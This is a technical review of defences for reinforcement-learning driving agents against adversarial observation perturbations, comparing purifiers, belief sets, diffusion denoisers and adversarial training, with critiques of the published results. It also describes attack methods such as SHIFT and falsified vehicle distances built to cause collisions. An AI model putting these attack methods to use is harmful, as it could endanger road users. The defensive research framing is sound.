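A purifier is designed to minimise reconstruction error, the difference between its estimate and the true observation. The harm from that error depends on the policy. A perturbation of 0.05 in each of 26 entries shifted the linear policy's acceleration by 4.9 m/s². If a purifier cuts the error in every entry to 0.01, but the remaining errors all push the action in the same direction, the action still changes by 26 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.13, or about 1 m/s². After two seconds, the car is 2 m from where it should be. If the errors have random signs, the typical change is only 0.2 m/s². A low average error is therefore weak evidence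 of safety, because the remaining error may be the part that the adversary aligned with the policy's weights.

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this relation:

V_clean − V_attacked ≤ ζ · max ‖T_train(s) − T_test(s̃)‖

The left side is the expected return lost to the strongest attack. T_train and T_test transform the input during training and testing, and the maximum covers every true state s and every perturbed version s̃ within the bound. The paper calls ζ independent of the policy, but its formula for ζ contains K, the most that the average action can change per unit change in the observation. ζ also grows as the policy becomes less random. It would be infinite for a TD3 agent, whose actions are not random, so the result shows what to minimise but gives no guarantee for such an agent.

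The inequality suggests two designs. A defender can transform observations in both training and testing so that the true and perturbed versions end up close together, or leave training unchanged and reconstruct the true observation at test time.

### Discarding fine detail

The simplest transformation rounds each entry to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. If these are 0.1 apart and the program divides distances by 200 m, the agent receives distances only in multiples of 20 m. A car at 32 m counts as 40 m, and an adversary who adds 10 m achieves nothing, because 42 m also rounds to 40 m. But a car at 28 m counts as 20 m, and adding 10 m makes it count as 40 m, so rounding doubles the adversary's change from 10 m to 20 m.

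For the linear policy, these two cases cancel out on average. A push of 0.05 moves an entry to the next value about half the time, and each move changes it by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.05. Wider spacing makes the moves rarer but larger, which leaves the average unchanged. Any protection must therefore come from retraining the policy on rounded observations, or from the flat steps that rounding creates, which leave an attacker without a useful gradient.

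Vector quantisation rounds the whole observation at once. During training, the K-means clustering algorithm builds a codebook of typical observations, and the agent receives the nearest codebook entry instead of the observation itself. Luu and colleagues used codebooks of 100,000 to 500,000 entries. This is very coarse, since rounding each number in an observation of 26 numbers to just three levels would still allow 2.5 trillion combinations.

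Luu and colleagues tested both methods, along with an autoencoder, on SAC agents in five MuJoCo tasks. The table shows average returns under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used, which uses reinforcement learning to choose how to change the agent's action. In each pair, the first figure is for an attacker who knows only the policy, and the second is for one who also knows the defence.

| Task (ε) | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Rounding | Vector quantisation | Autoencoder |
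|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (0.15) | 6,859 | −962 | 899 / 719 | 4,569 / 4,103 | 1,384 / −154 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,476 | 1,028 | 1,774 / 1,521 | 2,997 / 2,634 | 1,499 / 1,176 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 6,242 | 1,782 | 5,968 / 4,019 | 5,211 / 5,193 | 3,280 / 3,011 |
| Inverted Pendulum (0.3) | 1,000 | 188 | 789 / 223 | 703 / 597 | 489 / 248 |
| Reacher (1.0) | −3.7 | −21.4 | −17.3 / −19.9 | −14.1 / −14.9 | −14.9 / −15.9 |

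Vector quantisation was the most robust defence against the informed attacker in all five tasks. Rounding worked well in Walker2d, where the spacing between rounded values was twice ε. In the pendulum task, where the spacing was only a sixth of ε, rounding gave almost no protection once the attacker knew about it.

Vector quantisation may be less robust than its strong results suggest. Luu and colleagues say both rounding methods are resilient because an attacker cannot differentiate through them. But an attacker can search with queries instead of gradients, as Zhang, Azad and colleagues did in highway-env.

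### Autoencoders

An autoencoder, such as the one in Xiong and colleagues' detector, compresses observations and then reconstructs them. Training on clean data alone does not teach it to undo an attack, so Luu and colleagues took true states from the agent's training, generated attacked copies of them, and trained an autoencoder to recover the originals. This took 15 to 20 minutes and left the agent's policy unchanged.

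The autoencoder helped in every task when the attacker did not know about it, but lost most of its benefit in Ant, Hopper and the pendulum task when the attacker did. Because the autoencoder is a neural network, an attacker who knows about it can compute the gradient through the autoencoder and policy together and look for a perturbation that survives the autoencoder and still changes the policy's action.

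Whether an autoencoder could remove a perturbation in the left turn would depend on which entries the adversary changes. SUMO keeps cars in their lanes, so a neighbour's distance and orientation are linked. If the adversary shifts the two independently, the car appears to be off the road, and the autoencoder could move it back. If the adversary shifts the car along its lane, the observation still looks normal, since a car at 44 m is as ordinary as one at 34 m.

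### Recovering the true state from earlier observations

Earlier observations can help to tell those two distances apart. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set of all states the world could be in, called a belief set. Each step updates it in two moves:

1. Extend the set to every state that the road could have reached since the last step.
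2. Keep only the states that lie within ε of the new observation.

Suppose the speed entries are trustworthy, a crossing car is closing at 12 m/s, and the adversary can change its reported distance by up to 10 m. If the agent observes 40 m, the true distance is between 30 and 50 m. Half a second later the car is 6 m closer, give or take 1.9 m for braking or accelerating, so it must be between 22.1 and 45.9 m away. The adversary now reports 44 m when the true distance is 34 m. From this report alone, the agent can infer a range of 34 to 54 m, but combining it with the earlier range narrows this to 34 to 45.9 m.

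The agent does not pick one estimate from the set M. For each action it looks up the worst value in the set, and then takes the action whose worst value is highest:

action = argmax_a min_{s∈M} Q(s, a)

The worst case for accelerating is usually the smallest distance in the set. Here that is 34 m, the true distance, so the adversary gains nothing from the false report. But if the adversary had left the observation at 34 m, the set would have run from 24 to 44 m, and the agent would have treated the car as 10 m closer than it was. The agent would therefore pass up usable gaps even when it is not under attack.

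If ε is correct and the limits on movement hold, the true state never leaves the set. Exact sets require too much computation for most continuous observations, so Sun and Zheng approximate them with a recurrent network that makes 30 guesses about the true state. They trained it on 30 recorded episodes with a random agent and a random attack. The guesses are not guaranteed to include the true state. The method also requires training the agent with the worst-case rule, so it involves more than purification.

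Sun and Zheng tested the method in a small maze where the agent observes its two coordinates, each between 0 and 10. The agent earns 200 points for reaching the gold, loses 50 for hitting the bomb, and loses 1 for every step. A PGD attack could shift each coordinate by 0.5, the length of one step. It cut the average reward of an ordinary DQN agent from 157 to −53, while the defended agent scored 176. The defence needed both of its parts, since the worst-case rule without the history scored −71 and the history without the worst-case rule scored 46. These averages come from only ten episodes each and some vary widely, but the gap between 176 and the rest is large. The tests do not cover an attack designed to mislead the belief set itself, which Sun and Zheng describe as an unsolved problem.

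They also prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by using the worst-case rule, compared with an optimal agent that faces no attack. The limit is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times a quantity Δ that is proportional to ε. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 19,900. In the left turn, the effect of speed on reward is enough to make Δ about 0.1 at ε = 0.05, so the limit is nearly 2,000, although no return can exceed 100. Δ also depends on the number of possible states, which is infinite for continuous observations. The proof therefore gives no practical assurance for a driving agent.

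### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program adds random noise to clean observations in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the added noise. The model can then generate new observations by starting from pure noise and reversing these steps. A purifier starts from the received observation instead and runs only the last few reverse steps. It may first add a little noise to blur the precise pattern of the perturbation. The network then removes the noise and much of the perturbation with it.

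Sun and Zheng applied this to two Atari games with image inputs, generating four purified images per step and again choosing the action for the worst of them. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a PA-AD attack that changed each pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score to −21. The defended agent scored 19.3. The unchanged DQN agent scored 18.8 with purification alone, so the purifier accounted for almost all of the improvement. This is the best evidence in these studies that a purifier can protect an existing policy without retraining.

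Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of the attack's strength because they trained the policy once, at the smallest ε. But they ran 10 denoising steps against weak attacks and 30 against the strongest. For a faster variant in Pong, they also varied the noise level and step count by attack. A real defender would not know which attack to tune for, so the reported scores may be somewhat optimistic.

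The purifier works in Pong because speckled pixels look nothing like a normal frame, and the speckle does not move the ball. In the maze, a perturbed position is just another valid position. Sun and Zheng observed that true and perturbed positions had nearly the same distribution there, so they used the history method for the maze and diffusion only for images. The 26 numbers observed in the left-turn task are much more like the maze's positions than Pong's images.

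### Restoring sensor data for traffic signals

The most recent of these systems does work with numerical traffic data, but it defends traffic signals, not vehicles. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a diffusion model between roadside sensors and the program that switches the lights. The model restores the current vehicle data from the corrupted reading, the preceding readings and the last signal phase. If some sensors have failed, it keeps the working entries and fills in the rest to match. Because it learns from several cities, it needs only a small sample to adapt to a new one.

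MDRC also assumes that a separate module has flagged the data as suspicious. In the experiments, MDRC cleaned attacked observations directly, so the results don't account for missed attacks or false alarms. The attacks were random noise, missing sensors, and perturbations chosen to mislead the signal controller. None targeted the diffusion model.

In the traffic simulator CityFlow, average travel time under noise and targeted attacks was 6.8% shorter with MDRC than with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based defence. MDRC's best result was in a network of 12 junctions in Jinan, where a targeted attack raised average travel time to 521 seconds. RobustLight reduced it to 388 seconds and MDRC to 286. Acting on recovered observations can still be worse than using none. With half the sensors missing in another Jinan data set, one controller averaged 912 seconds with MDRC and 756 with RobustLight,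 compared with 369 for a fixed timetable that ignores the sensors.

Li and colleagues also adapted the model to a SUMO network of Cologne using 50 samples, and tested it there only against random noise. MDRC removed 20% to 53% of the added travel time for ordinary vehicles, depending on the controller and the noise. The remaining delay is tolerable at a traffic signal, where a poor phase causes a queue, but a driving agent in the middle of a junction has much less room for error.

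### Costs in clean driving

A purifier changes observations even when nobody attacks, which lowers the agent's performance on ordinary trips too. Vector quantisation lowered the clean return by 30% in Ant and 13% in Walker2d, and doubled the training time in Ant. In Freeway, a game in which the player crosses a busy road, diffusion with the worst-case rule lowered the clean score from 34 to 29.

Delay varies more between methods. In Ant, the autoencoder added under 2% to the running time of tests, and vector quantisation added 20%. The maze agent with belief sets ran at 192 steps per second, or about 5 ms per step. In Pong, the slower diffusion agent ran at 6.6 steps per second, or about 150 ms per step, and a car at 13 m/s travels 2 m in that time. The faster diffusion agent took 11 ms per step. MDRC needed about 30 to 160 ms per recovery in simulation, depending on the attack. That is short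 for a traffic signal that acts once a second, but the upper end is too long for a car that acts every 0.1 s.

The purifiers also need clean data, and training the policy under attack can greatly reduce its performance. Sun and Zheng trained their maze agent under a weak attack, although its belief model had learned from clean episodes. The agent scored 13 under a strong PA-AD attack, compared with 177 after clean training. They describe the overall loss from such training as small, which does not match this result.

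The most dangerous drawback of purification on the road is probably error in rare situations, although none of these experiments measures it. A purifier pulls observations towards what was common in its training data. Suppose crossing cars usually drive at 13 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the purifier assumes that observation errors have the same spread. If a car really approaches at 18 m/s, the best estimate under these assumptions is halfway between the two speeds, at 15.5 m/s. From 40 m away the car will arrive in 2.2 s, but the agent acts as if it had 2.6 s. An adversary would try to make the agent overestimate the gap in the same way. Vector quantisation has a similar weakness because most codebook entries describe common traffic.

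Such errors might not show up in average clean performance. A test would need to include episodes with speeding cars, sudden stops or vehicles that ignore the right of way, and count collisions with and without the purifier.

### False states that look ordinary

All these methods rely on some difference between a false observation and a plausible one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SHIFT that removes this difference. Two of the researchers had designed one of the defences the team attacked, the diffusion defence for Pong and Freeway.

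SHIFT also uses a diffusion model, but to generate false images. The model learns from clean episodes to generate the next image from the previous four steps. During an attack, each denoising step also shifts the image towards one that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true situation. An autoencoder trained on clean images then makes the result more realistic. The attacker needs the agent's policy and value function, and the true state at every step. SHIFT sets no limit ε on the size of the change.

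One version, SHIFT-O, continues the true history. In a driving scene it can delete a pedestrian from a crossing while leaving the rest of the street in place. The other, SHIFT-I, continues the false history the agent has already received, so it can show a car past the crossing when the car has not passed it.

Sun and colleagues tested five defences in Pong, Freeway, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Three of them (SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN) train the policy to respond only slightly to small perturbations. The other two, DP-DQN (Sun and Zheng's method) and DMBP, use diffusion. DMBP reconstructs the true state from the history of received observations. The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step.

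| Defence | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack: 34.1 and 40.3) | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In AirSim, the diffusion defences kept about half the normal reward under SHIFT-O, but under SHIFT-I they did no better than an agent with no defence. The Freeway scores look better than they are. Sun and Zheng had noted that an agent that always moves forward in that game, whatever it observes, scores about 21. No defended agent clearly beat that score, and DP-DQN under SHIFT-I fell well below it. Under conventional bounded attacks, DP-DQN had scored 28 to 31 points in the same game.

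The attacks remained damaging at a lower frequency. When SHIFT-O altered at most a quarter of the images, DP-DQN scored 17.8 in AirSim and −9.2 in Pong, but its score of 64 in Doom was not far below the 75 of an unattacked agent. SHIFT-I at the same setting keeps sending invented images between the harmful ones, so it is not really a sparse attack.

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT's images also look more realistic than those of other attacks. One of their measures is the reconstruction error of the same autoencoder that guides the attack, so a low value is partly a result of the attack's design. They acknowledge that when an object vanishes under SHIFT-O, it breaks continuity with earlier images, which a good detector might detect. They also acknowledge that SHIFT-I is consistent over time but would be revealed by a single true observation.

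An obvious response is to combine purification with memory, which Sun and Zheng had already suggested as a countermeasure to attacks that change the meaning of a scene. DMBP, which uses the history, gives an early indication of how well this works. In Pong, it scored −14.0 against SHIFT-O, compared with −20.6 for DP-DQN. Against SHIFT-I it scored −20.6, because the history it relied on was also false.

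An adversary hardly needs a method as elaborate as SHIFT in the left turn. Sun and colleagues had to build a generator to change what an image means, because small changes to pixels rarely change where a pedestrian appears to be. The left-turn agent observes 26 numbers, so an adversary can change the meaning directly by reporting a crossing car at 44 m instead of 34 m. This stays within ε = 0.05, and the observation still looks ordinary. Diffusion's high scores in Pong are therefore a poor guide to how well it would protect this agent.

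## Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the agent instead of removing the false observations. An adversary perturbs the driving agent's observations while it learns, so the agent experiences the crashes that false distances cause and learns to avoid them. The trained agent needs no detector or purifier, either of which would add delay.

The group at Beijing Jiaotong University that developed the left-turn attacks has also trained two agents to withstand them. There is therefore more direct evidence for adversarial training on the left turn than for detection or purification. That evidence is limited to success rates against the adversaries used in training and similar ones, so it does not show whether the agents can withstand others.

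### The training loop

In its simplest form, the training alternates between the two sides:

1. Fix the driving agent's network and train the adversary against it, for instance with a reward of 1 for every collision.
2. Fix the adversary and train the agent in the same traffic while the adversary perturbs its observations.
3. Return to step 1 with the improved agent, and stop when a newly trained adversary achieves little.

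*Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* (2024) applied this procedure to a simulated highway, where the agent trained against attacks outperformed the original agent. Wei and colleagues use the same alternation for the left turn, which they take from Pinto and colleagues (2017), who modelled disturbances as an opposing player.

The two sides take turns because, if both learned at once, each would adapt to an opponent that had already changed.

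One round may not be enough, because the adversary finds weaknesses only in the agent it trained against. For example, if it lures the agent into the junction too early, the agent might learn to wait whenever a gap looks barely long enough. The next adversary may exploit that caution by making the car stop in the middle of the junction. If the agent then learns to keep moving regardless, luring it in early works again. This cycle can continue indefinitely. A common remedy is to keep some old adversaries and train against them too. The left-turn agents get part of this benefit from their replay buffers, which hold up to a million past steps and so preserve attacks by earlier adversaries.

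The loop also takes a lot of computation. The adversaries in *Sharpening the Spear* trained for 512,000 steps against a single fixed agent, so ten full rounds would take more than five million steps. By comparison, the agents in *Robust Driving Control* trained for 3,000 episodes, or at most 90,000 steps. Shortening the adversary's training saves time, but the agent then trains against a weak opponent, so its success is weak evidence of robustness.

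### What to reward the adversary for

Many versions of adversarial training are zero-sum games, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent looks for the policy π with the best return under the worst adversary ν:

max_π min_ν E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

An exact solution to this minimax problem would guarantee that no adversary with the same limits could push the agent's return below the value found. In practice, the agent and the adversary are both networks trained by trial and error, and nobody knows how far they are from the exact solution.

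Fan and colleagues' IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning) and Wei and colleagues' CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning) both use a general-sum game, in which the agent and the adversary each have their own reward. The agent's reward depends on speed and collisions, while the adversary's depends on collisions alone.

The argument for this choice is that, under the left-turn reward, a zero-sum adversary does better by stopping the car than by crashing it. An agent trained against such an adversary could learn to keep driving even when its observations show danger.

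Much of this problem comes from the small collision penalty. In the earlier example, the car that crashes at step 17 would have earned 14.7 without the penalty of 1. Standing still earns nothing, so any penalty above 14.7 would make the crash worse for the agent than standing still. A zero-sum adversary would then aim for crashes too. General-sum training avoids the need to tune the penalty, but neither research team compared its method with a zero-sum version, so no experiment shows how many collisions the general-sum approach prevents.

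A general-sum game lacks the guarantee about the agent's return. But the finished agent's collision rate against the best possible adversary would be an upper limit on its collision rate, which is more useful to know for a car. As in the zero-sum case, a trained adversary may be much weaker than the best possible one.

### Planning over several steps

The adversary that takes the least compute applies the perturbation that does the most harm at the current step. It needs no training, and it adapts as the agent learns because it always uses the agent's latest network.

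He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, trained an agent called DARRL against an adversary of this kind. According to Fan and colleagues, the adversary combines FGSM with Bayesian optimisation to find perturbations likely to cause a collision. Bayesian optimisation searches without gradients, by fitting a statistical model to the results of the perturbations tried so far and using it to choose the next one. DARRL learns to maximise its reward while keeping within a constraint under the worst perturbation found, a setup its designers call a robust constrained decision process.

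Fan and colleagues object that such an adversary overlooks small errors that add up to a crash only several steps later. Their adversary is a SAC agent that picks a target acceleration at every step, and BIM then computes the perturbation. Because SAC learns from the long-run return, the adversary can learn to value an early perturbation that leads to a crash later.

A learned adversary takes time to train, can converge on one way of causing crashes and miss others, and becomes outdated whenever the agent changes. A one-step adversary may therefore be the stronger opponent early in training, before the learned one can cause any collisions.

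### Attacking every step or only a few

IGCARL's adversary perturbs every observation, while CARRL's may perturb at most five per episode. Constant attacks give the agent plenty of data on false observations, but most of the data come from harmless moments, and the agent gets little practice with true observations. Wei and colleagues argue that such training makes the agent needlessly cautious everywhere, and that it learns more about dangerous moments from a few well-timed attacks.

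Sparse attacks leave the agent few attacked steps to learn from. If an adversary attacks three times in each 30-step episode, a training batch of 64 randomly chosen steps would include only about six attacked ones. Wei and colleagues therefore store clean and attacked steps in separate replay buffers and take half of every batch from each.

This mixture also affects how cautious the agent becomes. The agent cannot reliably distinguish real gaps from false ones, so the value it learns for entering is an average over both kinds in its batches. In the earlier example, a crash reduced the reward by 12.3 and waiting three steps for a gap reduced it by 2.6. Entering is worthwhile only if the chance that the gap is false is below 2.6/12.3, or 21%, so the agent should enter if one apparent gap in ten is false but wait if half are. Filling half of each batch with attacked steps can therefore make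 the agent more cautious than the attacks in its own episodes would justify.

### Penalising changes of action

An agent can learn from crashes alone, but most recent methods also penalise it directly for responding differently to true and perturbed observations. The training problem then becomes

maximise E[return] subject to E[D(π(s), π(s′))] ≤ d

where s is the clean observation, s′ the perturbed one, D a measure of the difference between the agent's responses, and d the tolerance. The trainer needs both observations for this, which is no problem in a simulator.

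A neural network cannot easily optimise under a hard constraint, so researchers turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

maximise E[return] − λ · (E[D] − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (E[D] − d))

The program alternates between the two lines. While the difference exceeds the tolerance, λ rises and increases the penalty. Once the difference is within the tolerance, λ falls again, sometimes to zero, and training gives more weight to the agent's reward. The constant α controls how fast λ changes.

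IGCARL measures D as the squared difference between the two actions, with a tolerance of 0.01. On an action scale from −1 to 1, this allows a typical difference of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s². CARRL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, with a tolerance of 0.1. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

D = (μ − μ′)² / 2σ²

where μ and μ′ are the average actions. A divergence of 0.1 therefore allows the averages to differ by 0.45σ. This is about 0.7 m/s² if σ is 0.2, but 1.7 m/s² if σ is 0.5. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint partly by acting more randomly, which does not make its average action any more robust.

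CARRL applies the constraint only to attacked steps. At a clean step, the two observations are identical and the divergence is zero, so including clean steps would lower the average. For example, if a tenth of the steps are attacked and each has a divergence of 0.5, the average over all steps is 0.05, which meets the tolerance even though the divergence at the attacked steps is five times the tolerance.

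The penalty may have been weak in practice. IGCARL updates its multiplier λ with a step size of α = 0.00005. If perturbations changed the action by 0.5, or 3.8 m/s², throughout training, the squared difference would exceed the tolerance by 0.24, and each update would add 0.000012 to λ. After 90,000 updates, one for every training step, λ would be 1.1 and the penalty about 0.26, compared with the 12.3 in reward that the agent loses in a crash. The paper gives no starting value for λ. Unless it started high or the program updated it more often, the consistency constraint probably had little influence when a crash was possible.

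Consistency alone does not make an agent safe, since an agent that always accelerates is perfectly consistent. Fan and colleagues add a second constraint based on the adversary's critic network, which predicts how likely a collision is if the adversary aims for a given acceleration. They apply this critic to the action the agent chooses on a clean observation and require its average output to be at most 0.01. In their illustration, an agent trained without this constraint accelerates towards an approaching car even though its observation is correct, while an agent trained with it brakes.

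The critic may become less useful as the agent improves. It rates the accelerations that the adversary aims for, but a robust agent no longer carries them out, so the critic may learn that all targets are about equally harmless and stop distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. Fan and colleagues illustrate both constraints with example scenes but report no success rates for agents trained without them, so the contribution of each is unknown.

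### Consistent lane changes, uncertain safety

An earlier experiment shows how much consistency and safety can diverge. In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in SUMO to choose between keeping its lane and moving left or right on a motorway, while the intelligent driver model controlled its speed. The agent observed 16 numbers, mainly the speeds and distances of up to six neighbouring cars.

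The agent acts on clean observations throughout training. After each round of driving, Bayesian optimisation searches for the perturbation that changes the agent's choices most, which affects training only through a consistency penalty. This protects clean driving because the agent never learns from crashes caused by false data, but it also never practises recovering from mistakes caused by false observations. IGCARL and CARRL let the agent act on false observations and experience the consequences.

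He and colleagues measure consistency with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and cannot exceed 1. They add its values for two successive observations. The table shows the average number of collisions under attack for their robust agent and for ordinary PPO and SAC agents in three traffic densities. It also shows the divergence for SAC and the robust agent.

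| Traffic | Collisions, PPO | Collisions, SAC | Collisions, robust agent | Divergence, SAC | Divergence, robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0046 | 0.00006 |
| Normal | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0012 | 0.00007 |
| Heavy | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.0040 | 0.00007 |

The robust agent's choices were 18 to 78 times more consistent than SAC's by this measure, but its collision figures were hardly better. In normal traffic, PPO had fewer collisions than the robust agent. In heavy traffic, the robust agent had 0.4 fewer collisions than the other two, but the results had standard deviations of more than 1.

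The attack was probably too weak to cause many crashes. SAC's divergence in normal traffic is equivalent to changing a 50/50 choice between two actions to about 53/47, so even the undefended agent barely changed its behaviour on average. The adversary multiplied the observation by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and added at most 0.05. If the same factor applies to every entry, as the formula suggests, distances and speeds grow or shrink together. A car that appeared 20% farther away would also appear to approach 20% faster, so its implied arrival time would not change.

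The reward gave the agent little reason to avoid crashes, because a collision subtracted 0.1 while a single step at 26 m/s added 0.74.

He and colleagues also trained a version without the consistency constraint, but it made no progress. They attribute this to poorer exploration or less varied updates. The comparison shows that their algorithm needed the constraint to learn, but it cannot show how much the constraint adds to the robustness of an agent that already drives well.

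### Left turns under constant attack

Adversarial training made a much larger difference in the left turn. Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL against an adversary that perturbs every step. The table gives success rates and, in the last column, average speed without an attack. SAC-Lag, which is a SAC agent with a safety constraint, and FNI-RL were both trained without an adversary.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Clean speed |
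|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 13.05 m/s |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% | 13.11 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 13.12 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% | 12.76 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 12.78 m/s |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.57 m/s |

At ε = 0.05, IGCARL completed 87.2% of its turns and DARRL completed 68.2%, while every agent without adversarial training completed less than 10%. The paper's headline improvement of 27.9% over DARRL is relative, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points. IGCARL still collided in 12.8% of turns.

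At ε = 0.01, plain SAC succeeded slightly more often than the two adversarially trained agents, DARRL and IGCARL. Both did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, and the paper does not explain why.

The comparison with DARRL favours IGCARL because the test uses a planning adversary, the kind IGCARL was trained against. DARRL was trained against one-step attacks and did not face a planning adversary until the test. Its lower success rate is consistent with the claim that training against one-step attacks prepares an agent poorly for planned ones. But IGCARL also differs from DARRL in its constraints, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training adversary.

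Fan and colleagues also applied two kinds of perturbation that their adversary did not choose. Uniformly random perturbations with a total length of 0.05 changed IGCARL's action by at most 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. In the gradient test described earlier, IGCARL's action changed by no more than 0.1. Both tests measured changes in the action, not collisions. They suggest that the policy has become less sensitive to perturbations in general, rather than only to those from one adversary.

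IGCARL also outperformed DARRL under attack in lighter and heavier traffic, by about 10 points at ε = 0.05.

### Left turns under a few well-timed attacks

CARRL trains a SAC driving agent against a PPO adversary limited to five attacks, using the two replay buffers and the consistency constraint on attacked steps. The next table gives success rates under the same attack limit.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Clean speed |
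|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.97 m/s |
| SAC | 89.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 9.2% | 12.81 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.68 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 100% | 43.7% | 23.3% | 12.7% | 12.62 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 10.98 m/s |

CARRL completed about 96% of turns at both ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, and its results hardly varied between training runs. The next best method was SAC-Lag, which was trained without an adversary. The adversarially trained DARRL did worse than SAC-Lag at every attack strength, although it had far outperformed SAC-Lag under Fan and colleagues' constant attacks. Training against one type of attack evidently does not ensure an advantage against another.

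Wei and colleagues report that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66 percentage points in all cases. This figure comes from ε = 0.07, where SAC-Lag collided in 61.33% of episodes and CARRL in 38.67%, a relative reduction of 37%.

The fall from 95.6% at ε = 0.05 to 61.3% at ε = 0.07 shows how abruptly the protection can weaken. If the program divides distances by 200 m, the largest distance error grows from 10 m to 14 m. The paper does not state which ε was used in training, or whether a separate agent was trained for each value. The drop could therefore have occurred because the agent had not trained on errors this large, or because no agent could do better with such false data.

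CARRL also outperformed the other agents in traffic conditions it had not trained in. When the probability of a new vehicle arriving was 0.3 per second, its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. When the probability was 0.7, its success rate was close to 100% at ε = 0.03 and still above 50% at ε = 0.07, while most of the other agents almost always failed.

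To test the value of sparse attacks, Wei and colleagues trained a variant called HFRRL against an adversary with no limit on the number of attacks. CARRL did better than HFRRL both in clean driving and under sparse attacks. The researchers attribute this to HFRRL's lack of clean training data, which led it to drive aggressively. But without the limit, the adversary no longer concentrates on dangerous moments and the agent hardly ever sees a true observation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Constant attacks need not harm clean driving, since IGCARL trained under them and completed all its clean turns. A fairer comparison would have given HFRRL as many clean steps as CARRL.

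HFRRL is also the only variant of the method that Wei and colleagues report. They did not train CARRL with a single replay buffer or without the consistency constraint, so it is unclear which of its parts are necessary.

In the test under constant attack, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are in percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, the share of episodes in which the car neither crashed nor arrived was about 33 points higher for CARRL. The agent had apparently learned to wait when an observation looked risky, so under an attack that never stopped, it could wait until the episode ended. This is better than crashing, but it would still let an attacker block a junction.

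### Several learned cars at once

Adversarial training gets harder when several cars learn to drive together and share their observations, because a false observation can mislead more than one car. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) studies this case at intersections in CARLA. Every car uses the same network, which combines the car's own camera image and a few numbers, such as its speed, with features extracted from its neighbours' images.

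The adversary alters a car's camera image with repeated FGSM steps that push it towards full throttle and the wrong steering. The attacked car may then pass misleading features to its neighbours. Because the cars share one network, a perturbation method developed on one car is also likely to work on the rest.

Wang and colleagues measure the collision risk between two cars whose paths cross by how long both would occupy the crossing area. Suppose one car would be there from 2 to 3 seconds from now and the other from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. They overlap for 0.5 s out of a total of 1.5 s, so the risk is 0.33. For several possible conflicts with risks P₁, P₂ and so on, the combined risk is

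P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

so adding a second conflict with a risk of 0.2 raises it to 0.47. A separate network learns to predict future risk in the same way that a critic predicts future reward, and a constraint keeps the cars in states that this network rates as safe. The calculation uses the cars' true positions, which the simulator can supply during training.

A consistency penalty, √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the cars from changing their actions when the adversary alters the images. As in the lane-changing experiment, the cars act on clean observations during training, and the perturbed images enter only through the penalty. Wang and colleagues justify the penalty with an inequality that bounds the loss of return in terms of the change in the action distribution. As printed, the bound can never exceed 1, which cannot hold for returns that add up over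 many steps, so the formula must lack a scaling factor, although the penalty still steers training towards policies that the attack affects less.

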